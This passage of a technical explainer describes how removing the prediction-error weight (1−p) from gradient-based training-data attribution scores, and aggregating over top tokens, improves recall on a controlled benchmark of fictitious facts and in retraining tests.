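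For-Value also excludes pretraining data, because the assumption of unconstrained features may not hold there. This restriction matters for the error weight because, in the retraining experiments of Li, Du and colleagues, badly predicted tokens were slightly more useful than average for training GPT-2's output layer alone, but not for training the whole model from scratch. For-Value scores only the output layer's gradient and takes the hidden states as given, so its error weight fits the case where only the output layer is trained. Fine-tuning all parameters lies between the two cases, because the hidden states start out useful but continue to change.

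## Removing the weight in a controlled benchmark

If the factor $1-p$ lowers the ranking of the texts that taught a model a fact, dividing it out should raise them. Yu and colleagues tried this with several gradient methods, first on a benchmark of invented facts and then by retraining a model without the top-ranked texts. The rankings improved in both tests. On the benchmark, part of the improvement comes from a second change, in how a document's token scores are combined.

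### Invented functions and routing rules

The Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT) is a family of small training sets for fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B. Its facts are all fictitious, so the model can only have learned them during fine-tuning. The training sets differ in one property at a time, mainly the number of documents that state each fact, which ranges from 1 to 50. Most experiments use 50 facts and three training runs that differ only in the order of the data.

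In the task called function bindings, each fact is a function that returns the same value for every input. Yu and colleagues added the function names and values to the model's vocabulary as new tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the documents, each 109 to 170 words long, in seven styles, such as cheat sheets, tutorials and test files. A query reads "The output of f(67) is", and the answer is the single token for that function's value. The documents never use this phrasing or show an input between 1 and 100, the range used in the queries.

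A harder version of the benchmark adds one distractor for every document. Each distractor is a single line of about 12 tokens with the same wording as a query. It ends in the same value as the fact it imitates but is about a different function.

In the other task, routing rules, items arrive at a depot and go to either the Cedar or the Birch queue. Each fact is a rule for one category of items. In the luggage category, for example, a suitcase with a red strap goes to Birch and any other suitcase goes to Cedar, while three other properties make no difference. Each document lists eight worked cases and then states the rule in words. The queries use nouns and combinations of properties that no document contains, so the model has to apply the rule to new cases, such as a torn, heavy "valise" with a red strap. This task has no distractors.

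The models mostly learned the facts. Without distractors, they gave the right value for every new input when there were at least five documents per function. With distractors, average accuracy was between 78% and 99%. On routing rules, it rose from 69% with three documents per rule to 96% with fifty.

Without distractors, all training runs last about 1,000 steps, so a model given one document per fact trains on it 200 times, and a model given fifty trains on each of them four times. Both models are trained on each fact about 200 times, but the number of different texts that share the credit for it varies.

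### How the standard scores do

For a fact with $N$ documents, recall here is the share of them that appear among the $N$ top-ranked documents. A random ranking would score 0.02, or 0.01 with distractors. The last two columns average over different numbers of documents per fact:

| Method | Functions, 1 document each | Functions, 10 documents each | Functions, 50 documents each | Functions with distractors | Routing rules |
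|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| TRAK, 4,000 dimensions | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| TRAK, 126,976 dimensions | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The methods that work with one document per function get worse as the number of documents per function grows. Yu and colleagues call this dilution and attribute it to averaging each score over a whole document, which leaves the few tokens that contain the evidence with little effect on the score. For TRAK, compression is clearly also a cause, because keeping about thirty times as many dimensions raises its recall from 0.07 to 0.51 with fifty documents per function.

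The gradient dot product doesn't follow the pattern: it fails with the fewest documents and does slightly better with more. Saturation would explain this, since a document the model has trained on 200 times has almost no gradient left, while one it has trained on four times still has some. Consistent with this, the training loss ends higher when there are more documents.

The number of facts matters less for most methods, but EK-FAC is an exception. With ten documents per function, its recall fell from 0.67 to 0.22 when the number of functions rose from 50 to 100.

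Nearly every standard gradient score fails on the benchmark's distractors by ranking them high, but it is less clear that this ranking is wrong. A line that gives a value after "The output of g(12) is" does train the model to produce that value after this wording, which is what the query asks for. The benchmark counts the high ranking as a mistake because the line contains no information about the function in the query. Deleting the distractors and retraining would show how much they influence the answers, but the paper's only retraining tests use a different dataset.

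### Dividing out the error size

The alternative loss is the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. By the softmax formula, $p/(1-p)$ is the exponential of the target's logit divided by the sum of the exponentials of all other logits. So the loss is

$$L_{\text{nlo}} = -z_y + \log\sum_{j\neq y} e^{z_j}$$

Cross-entropy has the same form, except that its sum includes the target. Leaving the target out changes the gradient at the logits to

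$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{nlo}}}{\partial z_i} = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } i = y \\[4pt] \dfrac{p_i}{1-p} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The entry for a rival token is its share of the probability that the target didn't get. Multiplying every entry by $1-p$ gives $p-1$ for the target and $p_i$ for each rival, which is the cross-entropy gradient. As before, the chain rule carries the relation into every layer:

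$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{nlo}} = \frac{\nabla_\theta L_{\text{CE}}}{1-p}$$

When "all" follows the earlier text "So long and thanks for", with $p = 0.44$, the gradient of the negative log-odds is (−1, 0.59, 0.27, 0.14). If the model later gives "all" a probability of 0.98 and the other three tokens keep their proportions, this gradient stays the same, but the cross-entropy gradient shrinks from (−0.56, 0.33, 0.15, 0.08) to (−0.02, 0.012, 0.005, 0.003).

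The gradient at the logits can't vanish because its entry for the target is always −1. Dividing the earlier bounds on the prediction error by $1-p$ shows that the gradient's length stays between 1 and $\sqrt 2$, however close $p$ gets to 1.

The negative log-odds loss falls without limit as $p$ approaches 1, so a model trained on it would keep making large updates for tokens it already predicted well. Yu and colleagues train with cross-entropy as usual and use the negative log-odds only to compute gradients for the scores.

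### What changes in each method

For the gradient dot product, TracIn and the influence functions, the change affects only the training document's gradient, to which each token in the document now contributes the gradient of its negative log-odds.

Yu and colleagues still compute the curvature in EK-FAC, LoGra and TrackStar from cross-entropy gradients, because the curvature describes how the trained parameters respond to a small change, and training minimized cross-entropy.

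The query always uses the negative log-odds, in the standard versions too. With one-token answers, this doesn't affect the ranking at any one checkpoint.

TRAK already uses log-odds gradients and then multiplies each document's score by $Q$, which is one minus the document's average target probability. The new version drops $Q$. The idea came from an experiment in which Yu and colleagues removed $Q$ and the results improved.

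On function bindings without distractors, dropping $Q$ barely changes standard TRAK's average recall, which goes from 0.36 to 0.37. With distractors, recall rises from 0.00 to 0.24. The models had nearly memorized the real documents, so $Q$ was 0.007 to 0.009 for those, compared with 0.17 to 0.20 for the distractors. No amount of training would bring $Q$ close to zero for the distractors, because each one contains the name of one of many functions followed by a random input, and the model can't predict either from the preceding text. Two unpredictable tokens out of 12 are enough to give a $Q$ of about 0.17.

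When Yu and colleagues multiplied the other methods' negative log-odds scores by the same factor, $Q$, recall with distractors fell to 0.02 or below for all of them. So a weight based on prediction error can fail for documents as well as tokens, by favoring texts that contain something random.

### Counting only the top tokens

The usual document score averages over all tokens, including those that have nothing to do with the query. Suppose a document has 240 tokens. Five of them carry the fact and score 4 each, and the others get random scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The five add up to 20, but the random scores add up to between roughly −30 and 30. About 18% of irrelevant documents of the same length would outrank this one. If each document's score is instead the average of its five highest token scores, this document gets at least 4 and a typical irrelevant one gets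 about 2.3, so an irrelevant document rarely outranks it.

In top-token aggregation, Yu and colleagues split a document's score by position, as Grosse and colleagues do for their heat maps, and average the $k$ highest values, usually with $k = 10$. This works only if the informative tokens score higher than the rest. If the model predicts those five tokens with $p = 0.98$, cross-entropy multiplies their scores by 0.02, so they score 0.08 each and can't be told apart from the random ones.

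In one setting, the two changes need each other. The score is the gradient dot product, and the model trained on 50 functions with 50 documents each, plus distractors. Recall was:

| | All tokens | Top 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Negative log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

These figures come from a single model. The averages over different numbers of documents per fact give a more complicated picture:

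| Method and task | Cross-entropy, mean | Cross-entropy, top 10 | Log-odds, mean | Log-odds, sum | Log-odds, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product, functions | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient dot product, with distractors | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Gradient dot product, routing rules | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| EK-FAC, functions | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
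| EK-FAC, with distractors | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| EK-FAC, routing rules | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

On function bindings without distractors, the new loss accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The average still includes the irrelevant tokens, but they no longer obscure the evidence.

With distractors, the mean fails under either loss, largely because documents differ in length. The mean divides a document's total score by its number of tokens, which is about 240 for a real document and 12 for a distractor. Summing the scores instead raises the recall of the gradient dot product from 0.05 to 0.85. Most of the gain from top-token aggregation could therefore come from removing that division, and only the rise from 0.85 to 0.99 clearly requires selecting tokens. The sum is also biased, toward long documents, which are the correct ones in this benchmark. Top-token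 aggregation probably shares some of that bias, because a document with 240 tokens has more chances of containing ten high scores than one with 12.

EK-FAC is the only method for which selecting the top tokens works well without first changing the loss. Under cross-entropy, this selection raises its score from 0.06 to 0.87 with distractors, while no other method gets above 0.22 that way on either function task. The inverse curvature may already restore the weight of confident tokens, since EK-FAC ran with almost no damping on this benchmark.

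Yu and colleagues could make both changes to a cross-entropy score for six methods. Together, the changes raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, with the smallest gain for TrackStar and the largest for the gradient dot product. Because these gains combine the effects of both changes, they overstate how much the prediction-error weight alone lowers recall.

TrackStar's average recall with distractors was only 0.13, even after both changes. It applies a curvature correction to each document's gradient, then divides the result by its norm. Yu and colleagues suspect that this division favors short documents, but they didn't check.

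Repetition also remains a problem for EK-FAC on routing rules. With both changes, it finds 87% of the right documents when there are five per rule but only 41% when there are fifty.

### Which tokens rise

One document about a routing rule ranked 1,499th out of 1,500 for its own query under cross-entropy, with the highest scores on the names of items. Under negative log-odds, the highest scores were on the outcomes, the words "Cedar" and "Birch", and the document rose to 12th.

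The pattern fits what the model can predict. By the end of training, the model has been trained on the worked cases many times and accurately predicts which queue follows "Routed to:", so the error at the outcome is small. The noun changes from document to document, so the model can't predict it when it first appears in the title. Cross-entropy therefore gives more weight to the noun, which carries little information about the rule. But because the scores are by position, a high score at "Birch" doesn't reflect only the prediction of "Birch".

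On function bindings, Yu and colleagues counted how often each type of token appeared among the ten tokens in a document with the highest gradient dot products. Under cross-entropy, the tokens for function values appeared there 0.2 to 1.3 times as often as expected by chance. Under negative log-odds, they appeared 5 to 11 times as often as expected by chance, and no other type of token exceeded 1.4 times.

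This may also explain why function bindings are so much easier than routing rules. Each function's value is a distinct token that appears only in the documents about that function and their distractors. Once the score stops suppressing that token, matching it is almost enough to find the right documents. "Cedar" and "Birch" appear in every document about every rule, so matching the outcome doesn't help distinguish one rule's documents from another's.

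### Retraining without the top-ranked texts

Recall doesn't measure whether the model depended on the documents that a score ranks first. Yu and colleagues tested for this dependence on FTRACE-TREX, a dataset of real facts that Akyürek and colleagues built. They fine-tuned mT5-small, which has 300 million parameters, and picked 50 facts that it had learned from the fine-tuning data. For each score, they removed the top-ranked training examples for these facts, fine-tuned the original model again with eight random seeds, and compared its accuracy with that of models fine-tuned on all the training examples, which answered 86% of the 50 facts correctly on average.

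The largest removal took out 11,522 of the 1.56 million examples, as many as the answer key lists for the 50 facts. Accuracy fell by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Method | Published score | Negative log-odds, all tokens | Negative log-odds, top 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 8 | 40 | – |
| Gradient dot product | 7 | 22 | 23 |
| EK-FAC | 30 | 44 | 46 |

The standard errors are 2 to 4 points. Here the change of loss accounts for almost all of the gain, and selecting the top tokens adds one or two points. TRAK has no top-token version because its random projection mixes all positions.

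With TRAK's published score, removing more examples did not lower accuracy further. Accuracy fell by 9 points when 2,000 examples were removed and by 8 when 11,522 were. Without $Q$, removing the same numbers of examples lowered accuracy by 13 and 40 points.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to TRAK as its inventors, Park and colleagues, use it. In their similar test, the drop with $Q$ included was 34%, compared with 8% in this one. Their $Q$ was an average over ten models trained on random subsets, so saturation affected it less. They also removed more examples and measured the drop from 100%, so their figure includes some ordinary variation between training runs. Still, the contrast suggests that $Q$ does most harm when it comes from a single model trained on all the data.

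Most of the examples that mattered did not state the facts. Removing every example in the answer key, which lists those that do, lowered the score by 9 points. BM25's selection contained 76% of the answer key, and removing it lowered the score by 15 points. The selection made by TRAK without $Q$ contained only 24% of the key, but removing it lowered the score by 40 points.

Some of the additional damage spread to other facts. Accuracy on facts about the same relations as the 50, such as other people's birthplaces, fell by 12 points for TRAK without $Q$, compared with 4 points for the published score. For EK-FAC with negative log-odds over all tokens, it fell by 15 points instead of 11. Yu and colleagues note that the highest-ranked examples include some that teach what kind of answer a relation takes. Accuracy on the 50 facts still fell about three times as much as on these related facts,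 and accuracy on facts about other relations hardly changed.

### A gradient the training never followed

One objection to removing the weight is that the model was trained on cross-entropy, so each step moved the parameters in proportion to the size of the prediction error. The gradient of the negative log-odds describes a step on a loss that the model never minimized. The same objection applies to the influence function, because its derivation slightly increases an example's weight in the training loss. Yu and colleagues follow that derivation for the curvature but not for the document's gradient, so the new score is a heuristic.

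The retraining result is a good answer for the question of where a fact came from, but it needs an explanation.

Removing a text cancels every training step the model took on it, including the early steps, when the model's errors were large. Dividing by $1-p$ gives every token the same weight. For anything the model learned during the run, this equal weight is much closer to the early errors than the final error is.

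Equal weights give too much weight to tokens that the model could predict before the run began, since training on those tokens never changed the model much. The error at each training step would be a better weight than equal weights or the final model's error, and the estimator of Wang and colleagues uses it. Saving a few checkpoints only partly substitutes for measuring the error at every step. On function bindings, TracIn's first checkpoint comes after about 125 steps of ten documents each, when the model has already read about 25 documents on each of the 50 functions. TracIn's average recall over eight checkpoints was 0.21 with cross-entropy and 1.00 with negative log-odds.

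Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, provide a precedent. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that a version of TRAK with theoretically unjustified design choices beat the original, both at predicting the outputs of retrained models and in counterfactual tests, but it doesn't satisfactorily explain why. According to *Concept-TRAK* (2025), this version replaces the training loss with the squared length of the network's output, and the ordinary loss does badly because it depends on randomly drawn noise. Language models don't have that problem, so the precedent supports only the general point that the training loss needn't give the most accurate scores.

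Chang and colleagues report the strongest opposing evidence. In their 8-billion-parameter pretrained model, log-odds gradients with a weight of $1-p$ on each token reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.122. The score fell to 0.001 when they applied the weight to whole sentences instead, which is close to having no weight.

Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflicting results. Chang and colleagues searched 19.6 million sentences, while CATT's main experiments rank at most 5,000 documents. In the larger search, far less noise is enough to push the right text down the ranking. Chang and colleagues' model had also learned most of its confident predictions, such as word endings and common phrases, from text unrelated to the query. In the retraining test on FTRACE-TREX, the loss covers only the hidden words of each example, so removing the weight amplifies few confidently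 predicted tokens. No published experiment varies these conditions one at a time, so it is uncertain whether removing the weight would help in a search through pretraining data.

### One-token answers and other limits

All queries in CATT have one-token answers, so the benchmark can't test whether removing the weight from the tokens of a longer query also helps.

The models are also unusual. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned them with LoRA and computed gradients only for the 130 million parameters in the added matrices. Each model learned a single task and became considerably worse at others. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, accuracy fell from 49.5% to 31.5% in a model trained on function bindings and to 19.7% in one trained with distractors.

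Top-token aggregation requires a choice of $k$. Small values work well on function bindings, but routing rules need larger ones, presumably because the evidence is spread over more tokens. In a benchmark, one can try several values and see which finds the right documents, but this isn't possible when tracing a real model's output, because the right documents aren't known.

BM25 finds nearly all the right documents in every task, because the names of functions and properties appear in both the queries and the documents. It takes about six seconds on an ordinary processor, while scoring 5,000 documents with EK-FAC and the gradient dot product took 39 hours on a data-center GPU. Yu and colleagues call for datasets in which shared wording is a less reliable shortcut. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier built a dataset with this aim, consisting of 3,537 fabricated encyclopedia articles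 with paraphrases and decoys on the same topics.
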